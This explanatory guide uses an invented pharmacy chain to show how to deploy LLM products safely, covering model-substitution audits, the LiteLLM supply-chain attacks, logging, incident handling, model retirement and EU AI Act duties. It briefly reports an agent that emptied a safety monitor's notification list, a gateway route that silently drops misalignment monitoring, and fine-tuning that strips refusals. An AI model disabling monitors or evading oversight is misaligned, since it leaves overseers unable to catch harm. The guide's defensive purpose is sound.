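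A seller could make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the test works only for open-weight models. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²,

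where s is the surprise of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, σ² is the variance, and the sums run over all the tokens in the reply.

Honest suppliers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. These settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together. The test therefore first finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero. It then counts the replies with z above 3, and flags the supplier if there are more of them than honest settings would normally produce.

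The researchers ran the test on 26 endpoints that they had classified as honest from public information and a short check. It wrongly flagged each endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. They then simulated dishonest suppliers by mixing in replies from other models. The table shows the percentage of audits that detected the substitution when the cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies, supplier's default settings |
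|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83 | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89 | 100 |

An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip. The test is good at detecting unrelated models, but it can completely miss the previous version of the same model. It also isn't designed to catch mild compression, since the researchers counted suppliers that advertised 8-bit weights as honest.

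Two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. One compares batches of replies from the API with batches from a local copy. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks whether the API's replies rank evenly among replies from the local copy. The company ran this comparison itself and recalibrated both tests to allow for many honest settings, which made them less sensitive.

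The 2025 paper also warns that a dishonest supplier could recognise unusual test questions and send them to the real model. LLMmap's special questions have this weakness. *API-TAIL* used ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which are harder to tell apart from normal traffic.

A small pharmacy can't run *API-TAIL* on the chain's assistant because it doesn't have the weights. It can instead ask the assistant the same 200 medicine questions, with known answers, every month. A fall from 90% correct to 80% would stand out from random variation, though a fall to 88% would not. The contract should also require the chain to name the exact model version and compression level, and to announce changes in advance.

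### Gateways and shared packages

Many applications reach their models through a gateway, which gives developers one interface to models from many companies. The gateway may be an outside service, such as OpenRouter, or software that the application's developer runs. Either way, it handles the messages between the application and the models, and it often holds the API keys for several suppliers.

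A gateway can also affect safety measures further up the chain. OpenRouter's *User tracking* explains that if an application sends no user identifiers, all its users share one identity, and a block on one of them can affect the whole account. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* describes a similar field in its own gateway. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitoring applies to requests through the Responses API but not the Chat Completions API, so a gateway that converts Responses requests into Chat Completions requests could remove this protection without the developer noticing.

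LiteLLM, a popular open-source package for building such gateways, suffered two attacks in 2026. On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. Some victims had LiteLLM only because another package had installed it.

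PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads and put the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK reconstructed that figure and says it needs independent verification.

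*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to May, when a LiteLLM employee mistakenly published a file containing a master key. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10 an attacker used the key to steal a token with full control of the company's code. Releases normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could use one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

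On October 21, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malicious version. A signature shows that a package came from the expected publisher, so checking it would not have revealed this attack. The official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the whole program, was unaffected in March because it used fixed versions of its components, but in October the malicious version reached the Docker images too.

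The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

PyPI recommends two simple defences. A lock file records the exact version of every package and a checksum of its contents, so that a new release isn't installed automatically. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. A cooldown makes the installer ignore packages newer than a set age, such as three days. LiteLLM and PyPI removed the malicious packages within three hours each time, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked both attacks. But a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes,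 so a company needs a way to let those through.

The chain should also assume that a bad package will eventually get in. Its gateway machine should hold only the keys it needs, and those keys should expire quickly. If attackers get in, the chain has to replace every key the machine could reach, including the small pharmacies' keys.

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a classifier to find 312,868 security discussions among developers of AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. This count is approximate because their final test of the classifier used only 100 posts. They read a sample of 753 discussions and identified 32 kinds of security issue and 24 kinds of solution. Common problems included incompatible packages and unsafe deserialisation, in which loading a file also runs code hidden inside it.

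Model files can carry such code, so the chain should download its model in a format that stores only numbers. That won't reveal harmful behaviour in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues found few solutions for problems with models and data, and many of those were indirect. The chain can usually go back to a clean version of a bad package, but if it finds a hidden fault in its base model, it may have to choose another model and repeat the fine-tuning and all the tests.

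## Monitoring the product, handling incidents and changing models

Hidden faults often appear only when people use the assistant, so the pharmacy chain has to keep monitoring it after launch. The chain also has to watch for changes, because suppliers replace models, manufacturers revise leaflets and small pharmacies edit their prompts. In 2023, a supplier's change made a carefully scripted chatbot give dangerous advice.

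### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. A company called Cass ran Tessa, which chose each reply from a set written by experts. In late May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. A doctor might give a dieter the same advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA quickly took Tessa offline.

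Cass's chief executive told NPR that the company had upgraded its system in 2022 and added a question-answering feature that used generative AI. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both accounts can be true if the contract allowed upgrades without notice.

According to Cass's dates, at least five months passed between the upgrade and Maxwell's report. If NEDA had asked Tessa the same twenty questions every week, including "How can I lose weight?", it would probably have noticed that the replies no longer came from the script.

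### What to log and what to read

The chain logs the conversation, each component's output and the version of every component, including any paragraph the shop has added to the prompt. Without the versions, engineers could see that answers got worse on a certain day but not what had changed. At 20 kilobytes per request, a million requests a month take up about 20 gigabytes, which costs little to store (all figures for the chain are invented).

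Pharmacists read every complaint and every conversation that triggered the crisis reply. They also read a random sample of the rest to measure how often ordinary mistakes occur. If they read a larger share of some groups than of others, they have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all messages. Suppose 1% of messages end in a transfer to a pharmacist, and reviewers find 20 errors in 200 of those and 2 errors in 200 of the other messages. The raw error rate is 22 in 400, or 5.5%, but the estimate for all messages is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%.

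Software can count other signals continuously.

| Signal | What it might mean |
|---|---|
| Several complaints about one medicine | A faulty leaflet |
| The dose check withholds more replies | A changed prompt or model |
| A filter's alarms drop to zero | The filter has stopped running |
| More refusals, or customers repeating a question in new words | The assistant has become too cautious |
| Refill calls for medicines that the customer doesn't take | A prompt injection, or a model that confuses names |

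Each signal needs an alert level. If 40 refill requests a day normally fail the server's checks, random variation alone would produce 60 or more about once every year and a half. An alert set at 60 would therefore rarely be a false alarm, although real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, for instance after a holiday.

The alerts need testing too. In one case that OpenAI reported in October 2026, the safety monitor kept recording findings after an agent had emptied the list of people to notify. The chain can send a fake overdose message from a test account every night and check that the duty pharmacist's phone rings.

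### Safety logs and privacy

The chain's log also contains private questions about people's health. Removing everything personal would make it useless for safety, because a reviewer can't judge a child's dose without the child's age. The chain can replace names and addresses with codes but keep ages and medicines. After 30 days, it can delete the full text unless investigators need it, and keep only counts and version numbers. It should also record who opens each conversation. Anthropic records this for the conversations it retains, in a log its reviewers can't alter.

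A company that rents a model also has to consider what records the supplier keeps. For customers with zero-retention agreements, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, and its automatic safety checks look at each interaction individually, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Such checks can miss misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen login details are hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour.

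Anthropic therefore stopped offering zero retention by default on its most capable models. Since June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Each customer's existing settings still apply to other Claude models, and some customers have temporary exceptions for Fable. Cloud companies have to apply the same rule. AWS offers some models on its Bedrock service only to customers who agree to let it share data with the model's developer.

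Many regulated companies found this hard to accept, so Anthropic began introducing a compromise in autumn 2026. The records can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses them for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer then has to find staff to handle the alerts. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, would instead send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning signal without the text that triggered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

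Anthropic's design suits cases in which the customer is a victim, such as when its key is stolen. It looks weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the warnings would go to that customer. Neither system would help much if the pharmacy assistant recommended the wrong dose of ibuprofen. Anthropic's screens for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for stolen credentials, so only the company that built the assistant is likely to notice the error. A zero-retention agreement limits what the supplier keeps but lets the customer keep its own logs, so that company also holds the only full record of the model's inputs and outputs.

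### Handling an incident

Suppose a mother complains that the assistant gave her the adult dose of an antihistamine for her six-year-old. The chain has a written procedure:

1. Contain the problem. The duty pharmacist turns off answers about children's doses, without needing anyone's permission, and leaves the rest of the assistant running.
2. Preserve the evidence. Engineers copy the conversation, the surrounding logs and the exact versions of the model, prompt, leaflets and filters. They also suspend automatic deletion. An engineer who corrects the leaflet before copying it destroys the best evidence.
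3. Tell the people affected. A pharmacist phones the mother at once, because the child may need treatment. The chain then warns the small pharmacies, informs the supplier of any component that may be at fault, and makes whatever reports the law requires.
4. Find the layer that failed. Engineers replay the question 50 times and get the wrong dose 41 times. With last week's prompt they get it 40 times, and with last week's leaflets, never. Something in the new leaflets therefore triggered the error.
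5. Correct it and look for other victims. The chain restores the old leaflets and searches the log for every answer about a child's dose since the update. Pharmacists find 11 more wrong answers and contact those families too.
6. Add the case to the regression tests, with variations in the child's age and the medicine. The chain turns the feature back on only when the corrected assistant passes them.

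Every case in a regression set needs an owner who reviews it, because a correct answer can become wrong, for example when a manufacturer changes a recommended dose. The chain should also mark the cases where a single failure blocks a release. Otherwise a wrong dose could be averaged with complaints about tone and go unnoticed.

### Why the cause is hard to place

The replay identifies a change that triggered the error, but not who was responsible. A request from the model for the child's weight might have prevented the mistake, and so might a dose check that compared the answer with the child's age. The team that owns the leaflets could fairly cite the lack of both.

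The pharmacy chain can at least replay the incident, because it holds every component. With a rented model, the supplier knows what it changed on its own servers, the application developer has the prompt and the retrieved documents, and the small pharmacy knows who the customer was and whether she was harmed. The supplier may never have kept the conversation, or may have deleted it after 30 days. If it has also replaced the model, nobody can replay the incident. Contracts can reduce the problem by requiring every party to log the same number for each request, announce version changes and stop deleting records when another party reports an incident.

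Sometimes no single part is faulty. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes an invented hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients afterwards, with tighter alarm limits for those A rated high-risk and looser limits for those A rated low-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

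A's vendor then recalibrates its system on newer and more extensive patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them. Suppose C tightens its alarms for any score above 20, and the update lowers one patient's score from 22 to 17. The new score may be a better estimate of her risk, but C will now be slower to raise an alarm, even though C itself has not changed.

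The pharmacy could make the same mistake with its filters if engineers install a more accurate classifier but keep the old threshold of 0.5. The filter may then catch fewer dangerous messages, because a score of 0.5 from the new classifier means something different. Whoever changes a component that produces scores should warn everyone who uses those scores, and the test team should rerun the whole chain of systems.

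### Model names, aliases and retirement dates

A developer can usually request a hosted model by a fixed version name or by an alias, a name that the supplier moves to newer models. Google moved its alias "gemini-flash-latest" in January 2026 and again in May. An application that uses an alias can start behaving differently overnight without any change to its code, so a product that gives medical advice should use a fixed version.

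Even requesting a model by its specific name doesn't always guarantee getting that model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 its Gemini API began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's business platform apparently followed a different schedule, since Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model on November 16.

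Suppliers also differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. The table lists the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Microsoft and Google Cloud, along with recent cases.

| Supplier | Notice before retirement | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; sometimes about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on October 14, 2026, shutdown on January 14, 2027 |
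| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date usually set at launch, 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before, or 30 for previews | Two GPT-4o versions retired on March 31, 2026 |
| Google | No stated minimum; the date follows the release of the next stable version | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |

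OpenAI's notice period for retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is three months, half the minimum it promises for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model early if there is an emergency. Retirement dates can also differ when a customer buys access through another company. Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule for Claude models, and Anthropic advises customers on cloud platforms to check the platform's dates instead of relying on an email.

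Sixty days is not long for a careful company. If it needs two weeks to adapt its prompts, three weeks to test and two weeks for a limited release, it has 11 days left to fix anything that goes wrong.

Companies should also find out what happens on a model's retirement date. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. On most of Microsoft's pay-as-you-go deployments, the customer can choose between an automatic upgrade and letting the service stop working. Microsoft automatically upgraded the two GPT-4o versions in the table to GPT-5.1. A pharmacy should choose the outage, even though it is embarrassing, because staff would notice it within minutes, while an untested model could give wrong doses for weeks before anyone notices. The app should show a telephone number when the model is unavailable.

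The chain holds its own weights, so its assistant has no retirement date, but the chain may still depend on a hosted model to grade its tests. If the supplier retires that model, the chain can't tell whether a lower score comes from the assistant or from the new grader. It should keep the answers its pharmacists graded and test the new grader on them first.

### Switching to a new version

If the lab that released the 8-billion-parameter model publishes a corrected version, the chain can't simply reuse its adapter, because it trained the adapter to work with the old weights. It has to repeat the fine-tuning and the safety comparison, then compare the complete old and new assistants.

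It keeps the leaflets, tools and filters the same and runs both versions on 1,000 regression cases. The new version fails 12 cases that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed. The other 984 verdicts are the same for both, so they don't help to show which version is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 16 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

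2 × [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077,

where C(16,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 cases out of 16. Chance alone would therefore match or exceed this result about 8% of the time. That is weak evidence that the new version is worse, and no evidence that it's safe.

So the pharmacists read the 12 new failures. If all are needless referrals to a pharmacist, the chain might accept them in exchange for the lab's correction. But suppose only 11 are, and the last is an answer telling a customer with kidney disease that she can take ibuprofen. Engineers run that case 20 times on each version, and the new version gives the dangerous answer 13 times while the old one never does. The chain should hold the release because of that one case, even if the total score had improved.

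They should also read some of the answers whose verdicts didn't change. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarises Microsoft's process for changing models, a replacement can make summaries longer, leave out data fields or reorder tool calls without changing error rates. In the pharmacy, a missing quantity in the refill call would send every order to a pharmacist. The forum post *Gemini migration guide* recommends a load test, since a new model may be too slow for the product's traffic.

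When the new version passes, the chain gives it to 5% of customers. It assigns each customer to one version, so that nobody switches in the middle of a conversation. The 5% send about 50,000 messages a month, enough to reveal a common problem such as a jump in referrals, but a short trial can miss rare dangers. If the new version makes a serious error once in 10,000 messages, a one-week trial has a 31% chance of containing none, and someone still has to notice any that occur.

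Throughout the trial, the old version stays installed and ready to take all the traffic again. The chain should practise switching back once before it needs to. A company can't switch back to a rented model after its retirement date, so a company that changes models on the last day has no fallback. Switching back also can't undo refill orders that the shops have already filled.

### Switching a feature off

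The chief pharmacist decides in advance what will trigger a shutdown, because it is hard for a manager to set a good rule while dealing with angry customers. One trigger is a confirmed answer that could have seriously injured someone, if staff can't yet tell how many others received it. Another is a broken safeguard. For example, if nobody is on duty to receive urgent transfers, the assistant shouldn't discuss overdoses as though help were available.

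The feature should stay off until the chain has found the cause and tested the correction. If it can't find the cause, it should consider withdrawing the feature permanently.

Shutting down the assistant would also cause problems. Customers order about 1,300 refills a day through it, and taking those orders by telephone, at three minutes each, would need about 65 hours of staff time a day. The chain should therefore keep a plain refill form that works without the model and a way for customers to reach a pharmacist with their medicine questions.

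Some users depend on a product in ways its maker didn't plan for. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Willison observed that people who relied on the old model for life advice could feel a sudden loss when it was removed without warning. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users asked for more time, then withdrew it again on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date (OpenAI, 2026). By then 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people, some of them deeply attached to it. OpenAI said business customers could keep it in their custom assistants until April 3.

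OpenAI had good reasons to retire GPT-4o. Critics had described a version of it as too eager to agree with users, and OpenAI had added guardrails to its newer models to detect possible health concerns. But withdrawing such a model suddenly may do the most harm to the people most attached to it. A longer notice period helps them, as does a message inside the product, since many users never read a company's announcements.

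NEDA had little time to arrange anything. It had already decided to close its staffed helpline at the start of June 2023, and it took Tessa offline only days before that closure.

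## Working out which legal duties apply

The pharmacy chain's incident procedure includes filing any reports the law requires. In the European Union, some of these reporting duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 law whose obligations depend on a company's role and its product's purpose. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act, postponing the strictest rules and adding to suppliers' duties to the companies that build on their models. Earlier guides, including CERRE's, describe the Act before these changes.

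A company can find its duties by asking four questions in order. Is it a provider or a deployer? Has it become the provider of a new model? Is its use high-risk? Which transparency rules apply?

### Provider or deployer

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act with the changes marked. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. A company that builds a system only for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer. The lab that trained the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a separate role with its own duties.

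The pharmacy chain is therefore the provider of the assistant and its deployer in the chain's own shops. The small pharmacies are deployers as long as they use it under the chain's name. A small pharmacy may also become a provider if it has the chain build a version under the pharmacy's own brand. The customer is neither, because the Act excludes personal use. The Act would still apply to the chain if it moved abroad, because it covers foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU.

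The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, and they do not have to guarantee what any individual knows.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, the systems they build on their own models. A company that builds on someone else's model usually answers to a national authority. If a fault lies partly in the lab's model and partly in the chain's leaflets, two regulators may each examine only part of it.

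### A third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission set this high threshold so that companies like the chain wouldn't take on the lab's duties as well as their own whenever they fine-tuned a model. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the fraction is an indicator of the underlying criterion, which is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

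Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The chain's fine-tuning, at 8 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, therefore takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the lab trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens (an invented figure, like the others for the chain), that took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³, so the chain would have to run through its entire collection of chats 100,000 times to reach it. With an adapter it would need even more passes, because the software doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights.

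If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fallback that depends on whether the original model counts as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations.

| What the chain knows about the original | Threshold in operations | Multiple of the chain's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| It took 7.2 × 10²³ operations | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² | about 14,000 |
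| Compute unknown, systemic risk | a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1.4 million |

For this model, not knowing the original training compute would lower the threshold about sevenfold, but the chain would still be far below it. Even a company that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its own changes and new training data, not the whole model.

The compute threshold doesn't measure loss of safety. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, while a company could reach the threshold by using a third of the original compute to teach a model Finnish and leave its refusals intact.

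Lowering the threshold would probably be the wrong remedy, because it would make thousands of small companies write copyright policies and training-data summaries, which wouldn't prevent a wrong dose. Williams and colleagues' test of whether a company knowingly altered a model's safeguards addresses the danger more directly, but it misses accidental damage. The Act doesn't specifically require anyone to compare a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. Such a comparison is legally relevant mainly when the finished product is high-risk.

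### High-risk uses

A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruiting staff, grading students, scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess that product before sale.

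The July amendment narrowed the term "safety component". AI that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Toys are among the products covered, so that exception could arguably apply to a teddy bear that tells a child where to find knives.

Annex III does not list answering customers' questions about medicines. The chain's overdose filter, which sends some messages to the duty pharmacist ahead of others, is closer to emergency triage. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples of high-risk and other uses by February 2, 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still unfinished after the amendment.

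The assistant is more likely to count as high-risk through medical-device law. A system's intended purpose includes what the provider claims in its advertising. If the chain promotes the assistant as a way to look up leaflets and order refills, it has a reasonable case that it isn't selling a medical device. If it advertises that the assistant can work out the right dose for a customer's kidney function, the assistant could well be a medical device that needs outside assessment, and would then be high-risk, even if the weights, prompt and leaflets were the same.

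A system with a purpose on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on this exception has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

High-risk status would make much of the chain's good practice legally required. The provider has to manage risks throughout the product's life, test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, document it, and monitor it after launch. Deployers have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so the chain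 would need to check what those logs must contain before deleting the full text after 30 days.

### Becoming a provider by accident

Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. It also takes them over if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

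A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. CERRE illustrates this with an invented retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the provider planned for all this in its original assessment, the changes are probably substantial. CERRE also describes smaller changes that are much harder to classify.

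| Change to the recruiting system | What makes it unclear |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every advertised job | It affects more people, but the data and functions stay the same |
| Staff retrain it on the latest 12 months of applications | This is routine maintenance, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| Staff change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off | They use the vendor's own settings, but the risk may change |
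| The vendor moves it to a newer general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly, and the original assessment may not have covered the swap |

The original assessment is the baseline in every row, so its wording matters commercially. A vendor that plans for model upgrades and new job types in its assessment gives its customers room to make changes, while one that describes the system narrowly shifts the burden of reassessment onto them. Providers now often retire hosted models within a year or two, so a recruiting product whose assessment covers only one model version is badly planned.

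In CERRE's other recruiting example, a company makes no technical change to the underlying system. It licenses a general chat system and writes software that sends the system a job description, CVs and a prompt template. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general system a high-risk purpose.

Suppose instead that the company gives all its employees the same chat system as a general assistant. Staff in the personnel department still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. Or suppose a university's teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade students' work by hand against those answers. CERRE doesn't think the Act gives a clear answer in either case, and warns that a low threshold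 would turn a great many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems.

The exception for preparatory tasks may apply to the summaries. It is less likely to apply to the comparisons, because using software to evaluate candidates against each other looks a lot like profiling. A cautious company would allow the summaries and forbid the comparisons until the Commission issues guidance.

Agents make the question harder, because an agent with access to a company's files might start screening job applicants as one step in a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody decided to change a system's purpose. CERRE asks who is responsible when nobody did, and there is no good answer in the Act. A company can avoid much of the problem by denying its agents access to applicants' files.

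### What suppliers have to hand over

A company that becomes a provider in one of these ways needs information that only its suppliers have. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are more complex and change faster than the roles in the Act. The amendment strengthened suppliers' duties in several respects.

When a customer takes over as provider, the system's original provider has to cooperate with that customer. Under the amended Article 25, this includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers of general chat systems will presumably do so.

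A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the rule's list of systems, tools, services, components and processes, so it now plainly covers a lab whose model is used in somebody else's recruiting tool. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model. The amendment also made breaches of both duties punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

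Providers of general-purpose models have further duties, whether or not the models are put to high-risk use. They must document their models for the authorities, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and give downstream companies enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. According to the European Commission, that information includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type and origin of the data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents.

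Truly free and open models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties. The lab whose model the pharmacy chain uses may therefore owe the chain no documents while the assistant remains an ordinary product. If the assistant became high-risk, the law would require a written agreement between the chain and the lab, even though the lab may never have heard of the chain. The Act doesn't settle whether the lab's standard licence could serve as that agreement, or how the rule works when a supplier has forbidden high-risk uses. A company planning a high-risk product should get a signed agreement before it chooses a model, because its bargaining position will be weaker afterwards.

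The Commission has promised guidance on these points. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. CERRE still called such guidelines forthcoming in June 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published final versions since. The Commission may also recommend voluntary model contract terms.

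### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's general reporting duty covers serious incidents with high-risk systems. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

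A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. If a small pharmacy can't reach the chain, it takes on the reporting duty itself, so the chain has another reason to answer its emergency number at night.

The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The chain's engineers should therefore replay the mother's question on a copy of the system.

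These rules may matter less to the pharmacy than they seem to. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require a report about the antihistamine, however ill the child became. If the assistant is high-risk because it is a medical device, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical-device law has separate rules for reporting injuries. The chain should find out which authority handles injury reports before it needs to make one.

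### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction.

The pharmacy chain can put a notice in its own app but not in the small pharmacies' apps. For those, it can include the notice in the first reply of every conversation and use its contracts to forbid the pharmacies from removing it. A line at the bottom of a terms-of-service page would be a poor substitute.

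Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. What is required depends on cost and technical feasibility, and tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Marking a chat reply is harder than marking an image file, because a customer can copy the words without any attached label. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as some AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

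These rules have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks earlier. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that this extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

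### The ban on intimate images

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers "nudifier" apps, which are made to undress people in photographs. As Paul, Weiss point out, it also covers providers of general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards.

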